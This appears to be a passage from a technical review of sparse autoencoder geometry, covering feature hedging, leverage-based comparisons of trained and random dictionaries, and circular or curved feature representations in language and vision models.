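Critics objected that the autoencoder had not failed, because it receives only the activations, which do not show which axes the researchers had in mind. The researchers accepted that with equal strengths the diagonals are the natural description of the data, since every activation lies on a diagonal. With independent strengths, the activations fill a square evenly. Any pair of perpendicular axes can then reconstruct every point with at most two active units, and only the penalty on total strength favours the diagonals.

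The recovery theorems lead to a similar conclusion, since they require at least $2k$ dimensions, which is four here, and the network had two. The experiment therefore shows what the L1 penalty favours when the data don't determine the features, but it isn't a fair test of whether autoencoders can recover features that the data do determine.

### Narrow autoencoders and mixed directions

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an autoencoder with one hidden unit on two known features. The features were at right angles in 50 dimensions, and each had strength 1 when present. Ideally, the unit would represent feature 1 and ignore feature 2. Whether it did so depended on how the features occurred together.

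We can work out by hand what should happen. Suppose the unit fires exactly when feature 1 is present. The best reconstruction is then the average activation with feature 1 present or the average without it, whichever applies. The offset $b$ has to be the average without it, and the unit's direction has to supply the difference:

$$b=P(2\mid\text{not }1)\,g_2,\qquad d\ \propto\ g_1+\delta\,g_2,\qquad \delta=P(2\mid1)-P(2\mid\text{not }1).$$

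Here $P(2\mid1)$ is the probability that feature 2 is present when feature 1 is. The learned direction is correct only if $\delta=0$. The table compares this prediction with what Chanin and colleagues found.

| How the features occur | $P(2\mid1)$ | $P(2\mid\text{not }1)$ | $\delta$ | Learned direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Feature 1 only; the offset contains 0.2 of feature 2 |
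| 2 only with 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Mixed, with about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Mixed under a weak L1 penalty, correct under a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Contains some of feature 2 with a minus sign |

Chanin and colleagues call this mixing feature hedging. In the nested case, the measured share is a little more than 0.2 because the encoder also picks up feature 2, so the unit fires more strongly when both features are present. To allow for that, we can look for the single direction that captures the most squared length. Feature 1 occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with feature 2 on 5%, so this direction is the leading eigenvector of

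$$\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.05\\0.05&0.05\end{pmatrix}.$$

The learned direction's second entry is 0.236 times its first, close to the measured ratio of one quarter, which puts it 13° from the true direction. Mixing reduces the average squared error from 0.050 to 0.038, so reconstruction alone favours the wrong direction. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't correct the error, because the mixed unit fires no more often than a correct one would.

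The same effect changes the angle between two learned directions. Let the dictionary contain units for features 1 and 3, which are independent and at right angles, while feature 2 is missing. Suppose feature 2 becomes 20 percentage points more likely with each of them. The learned directions are then proportional to $g_1+0.2g_2$ and $g_3+0.2g_2$, and their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.2}{1+0.2^2}\approx0.038 .$$

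This cosine is nearly twice the typical cosine between random directions in 2,304 dimensions. If feature 2 were less likely to be active when feature 3 is active, the cosine would be −0.038. Ten missing features with the same positive relation to both units would raise the cosine to 0.29, even though all the true directions are orthogonal.

Hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse in narrow dictionaries, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity penalty and gets worse in wide ones. When Chanin and colleagues gave the autoencoder a second unit, it learned the true directions in both correlated cases but showed absorption when the features were nested. Setting $k$ too low also causes mixing, and one proposed test of autoencoder quality is based on this effect.

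Hedging and absorption can, in principle, offset each other. Chanin and colleagues used a Matryoshka autoencoder, which must also reconstruct each activation from its first few units alone, so it contains a narrow autoencoder inside a wide one. In a toy example with one general and three specific features, giving the narrow part a quarter of the weight in the loss produced almost perfect features. Giving it much more weight caused hedging, and giving it no weight caused absorption. They also show that a single weight can't always balance the two errors for every feature.

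They then looked for hedging in autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, where the true features are unknown. If existing directions contain part of a missing feature, giving that feature its own unit should remove it from them. They added 64 units to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and measured how far the old directions had moved within the space spanned by the new ones. As a control, they trained a copy without the extra units on the same text. They also subtracted the movement expected along random directions.

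The tests on Gemma 2 used dictionaries with 128 to 65,536 features. The movement was much larger at 4,096 features and below, but never fell to zero. In one example, a single added unit came to respond to stylesheets in web pages. The old direction that lost most of this component belonged to a unit for the "rel" attribute, which web pages use to link stylesheets, among other things.

The result agrees with the toy experiments, but the evidence is less direct. Chanin and colleagues attribute the movement to hedging because, in their toy example, absorption changed the encoder but not the general feature's decoder direction. It is unknown whether this holds among thousands of interacting units.

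Researchers set the conditions in the synthetic experiments, so they can establish that correlation or a shortage of units causes a given change in the directions, and measure exactly how far a learned direction is from the true one. The geometry depended on the feature statistics they chose. Independent features formed polygons, and words from real text formed clusters. Nobody knows the corresponding statistics for a language model's own features, so these experiments can't establish how often the same conditions hold there.

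## Measurements of trained dictionaries against random ones

Comparing a trained dictionary with a matched random control shows whether training arranged the dictionary's directions in any particular way. The fullest such study is *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, a 2026 preprint by Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó. Its central measure is leverage, which is how well we can read one feature separately from all the others.

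### Leverage

Suppose an activation is exactly $x=Dz$ and we want the strength of feature $i$. A linear readout takes the inner product of the activation with some vector $g$:

$$g\cdot x = z_i\,(g\cdot d_i)+\sum_{j\ne i} z_j\,(g\cdot d_j).$$

If we scale $g$ so that $g\cdot d_i=1$, the first term is the strength we want, and the rest is cross-talk from other features. Using $d_i$ itself as the readout is usually not the best choice, because $g$ can tilt away from the crowded parts of the dictionary. The best readout minimises the total squared cross-talk,

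$$\sum_{j\neq i}(g\cdot d_j)^2 = g^{\top}DD^{\top}g-1 .$$

As long as the directions span the whole space, the minimum lies at $g=(DD^{\top})^{-1}d_i/h_i$, where

$$h_i=d_i^{\top}(DD^{\top})^{-1}d_i$$

is the leverage of feature $i$. The cross-talk that remains is $1/h_i-1$. A feature with leverage 1 has none. At leverage 1/2 the total squared cross-talk is 1, as much as a single exact duplicate would cause, and it grows without limit as the leverage approaches zero.

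The leverages always add up to $n$, because their sum is the trace of $(DD^{\top})^{-1}DD^{\top}$, the identity matrix with $n$ rows. The average leverage is therefore $c=n/F$ for every dictionary of a given shape, trained or not. Averaged over all ordered pairs of features, the smallest possible squared cross-talk is

$$\frac{\sum_i 1/h_i-F}{F(F-1)}\ \ge\ \frac{F-n}{n(F-1)} .$$

The inequality holds because positive numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of reciprocals when they are all equal. Its right-hand side is the square of the Welch bound, so the Welch bound limits the best linear readouts as well as the cosines.

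Borobia and colleagues divide the left-hand side by the right. If $R$ is this ratio and $r_i=h_i/c$ is a feature's leverage relative to the average, their identity takes the form

$$R-1=\frac{1}{1-c}\cdot\frac1F\sum_{i=1}^{F}\frac{(r_i-1)^2}{r_i}.$$

This holds because each term of the sum expands to $r_i-2+1/r_i$. The $r_i$ average 1, so the average term is the mean of $1/r_i$, minus 1. Substituting $h_i=c\,r_i$ into the ratio gives the same expression. The excess over the bound therefore measures only how unevenly the dictionary distributes leverage.

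For example, three directions in the plane at 120° to one another each have leverage 2/3, and $R=1$. If two of them coincide and the third is perpendicular, the leverages are 1/2, 1/2 and 1. The average squared cross-talk is then 1/3 and the bound is 1/4, so $R=4/3$.

Random directions come very close to $R=1$ because they are all drawn from the same distribution and, in many dimensions, their leverages hardly vary. They cover the space somewhat unevenly, but the best readout corrects for that. For 2,048 random directions in 128 dimensions, Borobia and colleagues obtained a ratio of 1.066 when they read each feature with its own direction and 1.001 when they used the best readouts.

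### Forty released matrices

Borobia and colleagues calculated $R$ for 40 published matrices and for seven random controls that matched them in shape. They first scaled every column to length 1, since shortening a column lowers its leverage. $R$ was between 1.0000 and 1.0005 for the controls and higher for all 40 published matrices, from 1.0055 to 1.2018.

Of the 40 matrices, 24 are decoders of sparse autoencoders:

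| Language model | Decoders | $n$ | $F$ | $R$ | $R$, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 layers | 2,048 | 32,768 | 1.0055–1.1849 | 1.0001 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 4 layers | 2,048 | 32,768 | 1.0306–1.1704 | 1.0001 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 layers | 4,096 | 65,536 | 1.0178–1.2018 | 1.0000 |
| Pythia-160M | 3 widths | 768 | 4,084–65,536 | 1.0674–1.0749 | 1.0000–1.0005 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 10 layers | 576 | 36,864 | 1.0105–1.1351 | 1.0001 |

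The other 16 matrices come from LFM2.5-350M, a language model that combines convolution with attention. Each matrix maps the outputs of one layer's neurons back into the model's activations, and each of its 4,608 columns is the direction that one neuron adds. The lowest ratio among the 16 was 1.0083. The paper often counts these matrices as dictionaries, but nobody trained them to reconstruct activations from sparse codes. These ordinary weight matrices also have uneven leverage, which is a reason not to treat it as peculiar to autoencoders.

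The excess is consistent but modest. At layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, which has the highest ratio, the root-mean-square cross-talk is 0.0166, while the bound for a dictionary of this shape is 0.0151. If 50 randomly chosen features (the number this autoencoder uses) are active at strength 1, cross-talk adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.117 to a typical reading, compared with 0.107 at the bound. The error can be much larger for individual features with very low leverage.

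By this measure, training arranged the directions slightly worse than chance every time. Borobia and colleagues note that one might have expected it to do at least as well.

### Depth and width

The ratio varies greatly by layer. In each of the three Qwen models, it is highest at a middle layer and lowest at the deepest layer tested. For Qwen3-1.7B, it is 1.137 at layer 1, 1.185 at layer 9, 1.122 at layer 18 and 1.006 at layer 27. In SmolLM2, the ratio is also highest at a middle layer, layer 18, but it is lowest at layer 3. In LFM2.5, it is lowest at the second-to-last layer.

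Width matters much less, at least in the one case that Borobia and colleagues could test. They compared three dictionaries for the same layer of Pythia-160M, all with $k=64$:

| $F$ | $R$ | Standard deviation of leverage, divided by its mean |
|---|---|---|
| 4,084 | 1.0674 | 0.276 |
| 32,768 | 1.0749 | 0.404 |
| 65,536 | 1.0734 | 0.469 |

Leverage becomes much more variable as the dictionary widens, but the ratio barely changes. This is possible because the variance and the sum in the formula for $R$ weight features differently. A feature with three times the average leverage and one with a third of it each add 4/3 to the sum, but they add 4 and 4/9, respectively, to the variance. The extra variation in the wider dictionaries must therefore come mainly from features with unusually high leverage, which raise the variance more than they raise average cross-talk.

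Dead units complicate this comparison because their columns change the leverage of every other feature. The widest dictionaries are the most likely to contain them. Borobia and colleagues worked without activation data, so they could not remove the dead units.

### Autoencoders trained on a random model

Autoencoder training might produce uneven leverage whatever data it receives. A random matrix can't rule this out, since nobody trained it. A better control comes from EleutherAI, a research organisation that released two sets of autoencoders for ten layers of SmolLM2-135M. One set learned from the trained language model, the other from a copy with randomly initialised weights, and the training recipe and text were the same. Borobia and colleagues found these ratios:

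| Layer | Trained model | Randomly initialised copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0512 | 1.0038 |
| 3 | 1.0105 | 1.0045 |
| 6 | 1.0216 | 1.0057 |
| 9 | 1.0207 | 1.0061 |
| 12 | 1.0302 | 1.0063 |
| 15 | 1.1160 | 1.0063 |
| 18 | 1.1351 | 1.0064 |
| 21 | 1.0253 | 1.0063 |
| 24 | 1.0355 | 1.0065 |
| 27 | 1.0319 | 1.0065 |

The ratio is lower for the randomly initialised copy in every layer. Borobia and colleagues say that these autoencoders return to the bound. This slightly overstates the result, since a random matrix of this shape has a ratio of 1.0001 and fitting an autoencoder to the random model produces some unevenness. The resulting excess in the ratio is 5% of the trained model's excess at layer 18 but 43% at layer 3.

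Most of the excess therefore depends on what the language model learned, but the model itself may not arrange its features in the same uneven way. Splitting, absorption and hedging all depend on which features occur together, so an autoencoder trained on the model's activations could mix directions that are evenly spread in the model. The control rules out an effect of autoencoder training that is independent of the data, but not an effect of applying the training objective to structured data. It also uses a single pair of models, the only such pair Borobia and colleagues knew of.

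### Guaranteed failure, and duplicates

Leverage also limits how reliably we can detect whether a feature is active. Suppose every active feature has strength 1, and a rule has to detect feature $i$ by comparing a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a threshold. If $h_i$ is low, the other directions can rebuild $d_i$ with small coefficients, whose squares add up to $h_i/(1-h_i)$. For leverages up to 1/2, Borobia and colleagues prove that no such rule can be right for every combination of active features once their number reaches

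$$1+\sqrt{\frac{(F-1)\,h_i}{1-h_i}} .$$

Beyond this point, some weighted average of activations that contain the feature equals a weighted average of activations that don't, so a threshold rule would have to put that average on both sides of the threshold. The first version of the preprint stated the result for all leverages below 1. The current version corrects this and gives counterexamples. The correction doesn't affect the measured ratios.

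In each of the 40 published matrices, detection of at least one feature must fail once enough features are active. That number ranges from 13 to 45 across the matrices, which is 4 to 40 fewer than for the random control. The theorem gives a number of active features at which detection must fail, but detection may fail well before that, so it doesn't show that the random directions are "still safe" at those levels, as the preprint describes them. In one of the preprint's toy networks, the formula guaranteed failure from 11 active features, while an exact calculation put the limit at about 4.

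The guarantee concerns the worst possible combination of features, so it is a poor guide to ordinary use. In dictionaries of the Qwen3-1.7B shape, some combination of 48 active features would be certain to fail even if all leverages were equal, and these autoencoders use 50. The earlier estimates for random dictionaries showed that most features can still be read correctly in typical combinations at such levels.

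In the earlier example with seven stacked copies of the coordinate axes, every feature has leverage exactly 1/7, so $R=1$, but no method can tell the duplicates apart. Borobia and colleagues conclude from a construction of this kind that low leverage implies poor detection, but equal leverage does not imply good detection.

Duplicates barely affect the ratio in less extreme cases too. If we replace 1,000 of 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions with exact copies of 1,000 others, each duplicated feature loses only about an eighth of its leverage, because it already shared the space with thousands of other directions. By a rough calculation, $R$ rises to about 1.002. The ratio is therefore a poor detector of duplicates, and a moderate number of duplicate pairs can't explain ratios such as 1.1 or 1.2.

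### Cosines and eigenvalues in Gemma Scope

In *Feature Geometry*, a short undated online study, Walker compared the cosines between trained decoder directions with those between random ones. He examined the Gemma Scope decoders with 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions for 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, looking at pairs with a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1. Random directions of this shape should produce about 200 such pairs out of 134 million. The cosine distributions of the trained dictionaries had heavier tails. The first and last layers were relatively close to random, and the middle layers were furthest from it.

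Walker started from a strong form of the interference claim, in which a well-trained model spreads its features uniformly. He proposed judging each layer by how close its directions come to this ideal, assuming the autoencoders are about equally good at every layer. He also gave reasons why a model might fall short of the ideal, for example that fine-tuning could distort the arrangement or that training might never reach the best one. For the larger Gemma 2 9B, he compared autoencoders for the base model with those for the instruction-tuned version. The instruction-tuned model's directions were slightly less uniform at layers 9 and 31 but considerably more uniform at layer 20. This is hard to interpret because the comparison covers only three layers and has no repeated training runs.

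*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) measured the overall shape of the set of directions for Gemma 2 2B by fitting a power law to the 100 largest eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. The exponent was −0.47 at layer 12, but −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. On the fitted line for layer 12, the largest eigenvalue is about 8.7 times the hundredth. For a random dictionary the same size as Gemma Scope's, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives a ratio of about 1.1.

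Walker's result and this one agree closely, but they are not independent. Both studies used autoencoders for the same language model. The mean squared cosine also depends only on the eigenvalues of the frame operator, so a stretched set of directions must have larger cosines on average. If the slope at layer 12 held across all 2,304 dimensions, random directions from a distribution with that shape would have a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.029 instead of 0.021.

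Applying the same invertible linear map to every direction can change the cosines a great deal, but it leaves the leverages unchanged because the map cancels out of $d_i^{\top}(DD^{\top})^{-1}d_i$. The leverages change only when the columns are then rescaled to length 1, and for the stretched random cloud this would raise $R$ only to about 1.002. Stretching the whole dictionary is therefore not enough to produce ratios of 1.1 or 1.2. Some features must have many competitors nearby while others have few, even after we correct for the overall shape. None of these studies reports both leverage and eigenvalues for the same dictionary, so it is unknown how closely the two departures from random dictionaries are related.

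Li and colleagues also estimated how clustered the directions are, compared with a normal distribution with the same covariance. Their account is inconsistent because they define higher values as more clustering, yet they report lower values in the middle layers and describe those layers as especially clustered.

### Directions in a vision model

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang et al., 2025) studied DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. Its dictionary had 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions, with eight active features per image patch. The paper compared this dictionary with random directions and with a set arranged to minimize coherence.

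The trained directions overlapped more than random ones. The distribution of their pairwise cosines had heavier tails and a flatter central peak than that of either comparison set. The eigenvalues also fell off faster, so the directions were concentrated in part of the space. The tails included some nearly opposite pairs, such as features for white and black shirts. For each of several visual tasks, the 100 most important features were more similar to one another than randomly chosen features were.

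Part of this may come from the autoencoder's design. To make repeated training runs agree, Fel and colleagues required each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which they approximated with 128,000 representative points. If the activations vary mainly in a few dimensions, the directions have to as well. Fel and colleagues also suggest a more general cause, which is that an autoencoder reduces squared error most by assigning more directions to the dimensions where activations vary most. In Gemma, though, Li and colleagues found that the eigenvalues fell off much faster for the feature directions than for the activations, which the shape of the activations alone would not explain.

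### Features that fire together

Li and colleagues tested whether features that fire in the same documents also have similar directions. Using 50,000 documents, they recorded which of the roughly 16,000 features in a layer 12 autoencoder fired within the same block of 256 tokens. They then sorted the features into groups, which they call lobes, from these records alone. One lobe was active mainly on code and mathematics. When they allowed three lobes, the other two split English text roughly into dialogue and short messages in one and scientific papers in the other.

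They used two controls. For the first, they grouped the features again by cosine similarity and found that the two groupings matched 954 standard deviations better than with shuffled labels. For the second, they trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. On features it had not seen, it was 74 standard deviations more accurate than a classifier trained on random directions. These figures make chance an implausible explanation, but they don't measure how strong the relation is.

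Fel and colleagues did measure its strength in DINOv2, by correlating how much each pair of features fires together with the cosine between their directions. The correlation was only 0.28, which accounts for 8% of the variance. They also point out that the method may produce some of it automatically. Suppose we multiply each pair's co-activation by its cosine and add up the products over all pairs, counting each feature with itself:

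$$\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_x z_i z_j\Big)(d_i\cdot d_j)=\sum_x\Big\|\sum_i z_i d_i\Big\|^2 .$$

The right-hand side is the total squared length of the reconstructions, so the sum can't be negative. The Gemma study's controls, shuffled labels and random directions, don't rule out a link that comes from reconstruction, because neither would reproduce it. The link is less direct in that study, however, because two features that fire in the same block of 256 tokens often fire on different tokens.

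Li and colleagues also looked for parallelograms like the one formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". They searched for clusters among the differences between pairs of feature directions, but found "mostly noise". To investigate, they examined the layer 0 activations for pairs of words with a known relation, such as countries and their capitals. The parallelograms were poor there too, partly because the strongest pattern in the differences was word length.

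The parallelograms became much clearer after linear discriminant analysis, which finds the projection that best separates labelled groups. Some improvement is to be expected, because the method is given the word pairs that share a relation and looks for a projection in which they line up. Li and colleagues describe no comparison with shuffled relations, which would show how much improvement to expect. The result also concerns activations, so it is not evidence that trained dictionaries contain such parallelograms.

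### Departures from randomness and quality

Across the studies, the directions in trained dictionaries are less evenly spread than those in random ones. This holds for language models and a vision model, and for different autoencoder designs. Most of the evidence also suggests that trained dictionaries differ more from random ones in middle layers, though leverage in SmolLM2 and LFM2.5 doesn't follow a simple pattern.

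These results don't show that the trained dictionaries are bad. A random dictionary is nearly perfect by the leverage measure but useless as a description of a language model. In the SmolLM2 comparison, the autoencoders trained on the randomly initialised copy had the better ratio in all ten layers, although that model had learned nothing. A score that rewarded closeness to the bound would therefore rank them higher in every layer.

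A larger departure from the random baseline isn't a sign of quality either. Learned directions can overlap because the underlying features do, as in the networks that placed related words close together, or because of hedging, which mixes orthogonal features. Both produce heavier tails than chance, and a histogram of cosines does not distinguish them.

Networks with nearly the same $R$ can also differ in how many features can be active before detection becomes unreliable. Borobia and colleagues trained small networks to compute twice as many features as they had neurons. With 200 neurons and a loss based on the fourth power of the error, the trained networks had a ratio of 1.0002, and untrained ones had 1.0049. Both are close to the bound, but a threshold rule could always detect every feature with up to about eight active in the trained networks and only about six in the untrained ones.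 Networks trained with squared error had a ratio of about 30, and detection was unreliable with just two active features. The ratio was that large because the directions had very different lengths, which can't happen in a decoder with columns of length 1.

Borobia and colleagues did not test whether their ratio predicts anything researchers want from an autoencoder, such as accurate reconstruction or features that reliably steer the model. One reason to expect a weak relation at best is that the ratio does not depend on which features fire together.

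## Circles, curves and hierarchies among the directions

The cosine histogram, the eigenvalues and the leverages don't depend on what the features mean. Swapping the labels of the "Monday" and base64 directions in a trained dictionary, for example, would change none of them. To find out whether features with related meanings have related directions, researchers have to look at particular groups of features, and the best-known groups are the days of the week and the months of the year.

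### Weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one direction. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Map location might fail this test because it splits into latitude and longitude, and dog breed might fail because the breeds exclude one another.

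They began their search by grouping the decoder's feature directions by cosine similarity, for example by linking every pair above a threshold and treating each connected set as a cluster. They then reconstructed activations from each cluster's features alone and plotted the results along their principal components.

In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, one cluster of features arranged the weekdays in order around a circle, and other clusters did the same for the months and the years of the twentieth century. Weekdays and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked how strongly the features were active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

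Engels and colleagues also scored all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters for irreducibility. The weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th, which agrees with the plots. It is unclear what, if anything, the eight highest-scoring clusters represent.

A researcher who re-examined the GPT-2 weekday features found that their decoder directions were in the right order around the circle, but that this was much harder to see than in the reconstructed activations. The features also tended to fire on several days at different strengths. A day's position on the circle therefore depends on how strongly each feature fires as well as on the features' directions.

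Engels and colleagues tested whether language models use these circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They then changed the activation at the weekday or month token by fitting a circle to its top five principal components, moving the point to another day or month, and setting everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

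The same intervention worked in the plane they had found by clustering the autoencoder's directions, which shows that the model uses that plane. They measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a negative number means the intervention succeeded. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average was −2.01 with the autoencoder's plane and −2.58 with a plane fitted directly to the activations. When they used the same two planes at layer 6, the averages were −2.32 and 0.03, so the autoencoder's plane carried over better to a nearby layer.

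GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, about as many as guessing would give. A circle among the directions is therefore not evidence that the model can do calendar arithmetic.

### What superposition leaves out

Mendel argued in 2024 that results like these expose a gap in the superposition hypothesis. The hypothesis explains that directions overlap because there are more features than dimensions, but not which features overlap. If lack of space were the only cause, any nearly orthogonal arrangement would work equally well.

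Mendel's test of an explanation is whether someone else could use it to build a working substitute. Suppose we tell a colleague what every feature means and when it fires, and she gives each one a random direction. Her activation space would have the right features, but the weekdays would no longer form a circle, and later layers could not use the angle to add days. We could send her the decoder matrix, which contains the original directions, but he doesn't count a table of unexplained numbers as an explanation. He also pointed to two-dimensional maps of feature directions, in which related features sit together, and to feature splitting, where the narrower features stay close to the broad one they replace. He thought it quite likely that a better theory would replace superposition instead of adding to it.

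A co-author of the circle paper agreed that the picture of independent, nearly orthogonal features was wrong, but reported that striking shapes were rare. The team had inspected plots of 500 GPT-2 clusters, and most showed nothing obviously interesting. Among about 2,000 clusters in Mistral 7B, only the weekdays and the months stood out. These results are evidence against circles being common, although two-dimensional plots could hide shapes with more dimensions. They don't affect Mendel's other evidence, because it requires only that related features be close together.

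Correlations between features can also be enough to explain the placement, if "correlations" means how often the features occur together in the data. The toy networks of Prieto and colleagues arranged the months in a circle for this reason. Citing the cosines between the directions would only restate the placement, because the cosine matrix already determines it up to a rotation or reflection.

A short calculation shows how a circle can arise. Suppose the similarity between two weekdays depends only on how many days apart they are, say 0.5 for neighbours, 0.2 for two days and 0.1 for three. The eigenvectors of the resulting seven-by-seven matrix are then waves around the week. The largest eigenvalue, 2.6, belongs to a component that all seven days share. The next, 1.35, belongs to the pair

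$$\cos\frac{2\pi j}{7},\qquad \sin\frac{2\pi j}{7},$$

where $j$ numbers the days. These are the coordinates of seven points in order on a circle. The remaining eigenvalues are 0.54 and 0.30, so the best two-dimensional map of the differences between the days is a regular heptagon.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) makes a similar case for categories. It uses co-occurrence statistics to predict how word2vec, an early method for turning words into vectors, arranges the words of a taxonomy. The leading principal components should separate the broadest categories, and later components should separate finer ones. The prediction held for word2vec and matched the representations in large language models. It also fits Li and colleagues' finding that features that fire together tend to have similar directions.

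Co-occurrence could therefore supply much of what Mendel found missing. It also fits the intervention results, since a model can learn a circle from word statistics and then use it for arithmetic. But a co-occurrence table for 16,384 features has as many entries as the cosine matrix, so it is no easier to understand. The explanation is short only where the table follows a simple rule, as it does for the days of the week.

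### Covering a curve with straight directions

A circle needs only two dimensions, so a few directions can represent it exactly. An autoencoder may nevertheless use many.

Suppose $N$ feature directions are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. If only one unit can be active at a time, a point on the circle at angle $\theta$ from the nearest direction has error $\sin\theta$, so the worst error is $\sin(\pi/N)$. If two neighbouring units can be active together, four directions are enough to reconstruct every point exactly, but adding more still reduces the average total activation, which is $\tan(\pi/N)/(\pi/N)$.

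| Directions | Worst error, one active unit | Cosine between neighbours | Average total strength, two active units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 1.006 |
| 315 | 0.01 | 0.9998 | 1.00003 |

Getting within 1% of every point with one active unit takes 315 directions, each almost parallel to its neighbours.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. Let a feature vary in all directions over at least part of an $m$-dimensional space, and let at most $j<m$ units be active on it at once. To bring the error below a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the feature's length, a dictionary needs at least

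$$C\left(\frac1\varepsilon\right)^{(m-j)/j}$$

directions, where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. For a six-dimensional feature and an error of 10%, the power is 100,000 with one active unit and 10 with three. With six active units, six directions suffice and the error is zero (the proof allows negative strengths, so a ReLU autoencoder needs more).

This bound matters only when active units are scarce. The L1 penalty favours extra directions even when active units are plentiful, because one unit that points between two others can replace both at lower total strength, as in the labrador example. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any other direction in the feature's space to the basis lowers the average loss, if the codes are optimal and the penalty is not too large.

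Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) observed this in training in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. (A "manifold" here is a curve or curved surface on which a feature's values lie.) When they trained L1 autoencoders on a circle, those with more units covered it with more directions, each active on a shorter arc. The extra units reduced the loss only slightly, as the last column of the table suggests.

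### Whether curves use up the dictionary

Even a slight saving could matter if the feature is common. Each unit that an autoencoder spends on a better covering of a common curve is unavailable for a rare feature. Michaud and colleagues describe this as an allocation problem. Let the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature be proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and let its loss with $N_i$ units be proportional to $N_i^{-\beta}$. At the optimum, one more unit must save the same amount on every feature, which gives

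$$N_i\ \propto\ i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)} .$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the width $F$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the most common features take up a fixed share of the units as the dictionary widens, and the number of features found grows only as $F^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. A single common curve can cause this. In one simulation where every other feature was an ordinary direction, an autoencoder with 100 million units found only 3 million features.

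It is hard to tell which case applies to real autoencoders. Michaud and colleagues measured $\beta\approx0.05$ for spheres in six to eight dimensions. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often features fire in two Gemma Scope dictionaries, where frequency falls with rank at slopes between −0.57 and −0.74. But they define the slope as $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative, so the estimate does not support the worrying case. Another rough estimate of $\alpha$, based on how language models improve with size, is between 0.07 and 0.34.

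The shape of the feature may matter more than these exponents. Real features vary in strength, so their points fill a ring or a cone instead of a thin circle. When Michaud and colleagues let the radius vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about $2m$ units for an $m$-dimensional feature, which is the number needed for a pair of opposite directions along each axis.

The encoder probably explains this. The reduction in total strength is the same at every radius, so the loss would still favour more directions. But a ReLU unit fires only on one side of a straight line. A line at distance 0.45 from the centre cuts off an arc of 52° at radius 0.5 and 154° at radius 2, so no unit can respond to the same narrow range of angles at every radius. The JumpReLU autoencoders that Michaud and colleagues tested have the same limitation and also levelled off. TopK compares units with one another,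 so a TopK unit could in principle respond to a narrow range of angles at any radius.

If trained dictionaries covered many curves finely, many directions would have a nearly parallel neighbour. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues found nearest-neighbour cosines well above those of random directions, but few extremely high ones. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 directions had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. In the dictionary where they examined these pairs, which had about 262,000 features, the neighbour was always dead. The live features often fired on single digits or letters. The autoencoder may have begun to cover a curve there and then dropped the surplus features, but this is a guess. An autoencoder for the image model Inception-v1 had a larger share of near-duplicates, which may simply be copies of the same feature.

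### Features that share a curve

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways for a dictionary to represent a curve. In capture, a small fixed group of features is active all along the curve and serves as a coordinate system. In shattering, different features cover different stretches and rarely fire together. In dilution, many partly redundant features overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

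TopK autoencoders were first trained on mixtures of known shapes in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. They captured the shapes best at about $k=4$. Smaller values led to shattering and larger ones to dilution.

They then examined five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with $k$ set to 64, 128 or 256. For concepts such as colour, temperature and age, the activations lay on smooth, low-dimensional curves and surfaces. The autoencoders reconstructed these shapes but needed far more features than the shapes had dimensions, which is dilution. Among the features for calendar years, some fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others responded to the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the work by the research company Goodfire, also describes temperature, with a feature for cold weather at one end of the curve and one for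 extreme heat at the other. Both labels are accurate, but someone reading either one would not learn that the model represents temperature as a continuous scale.

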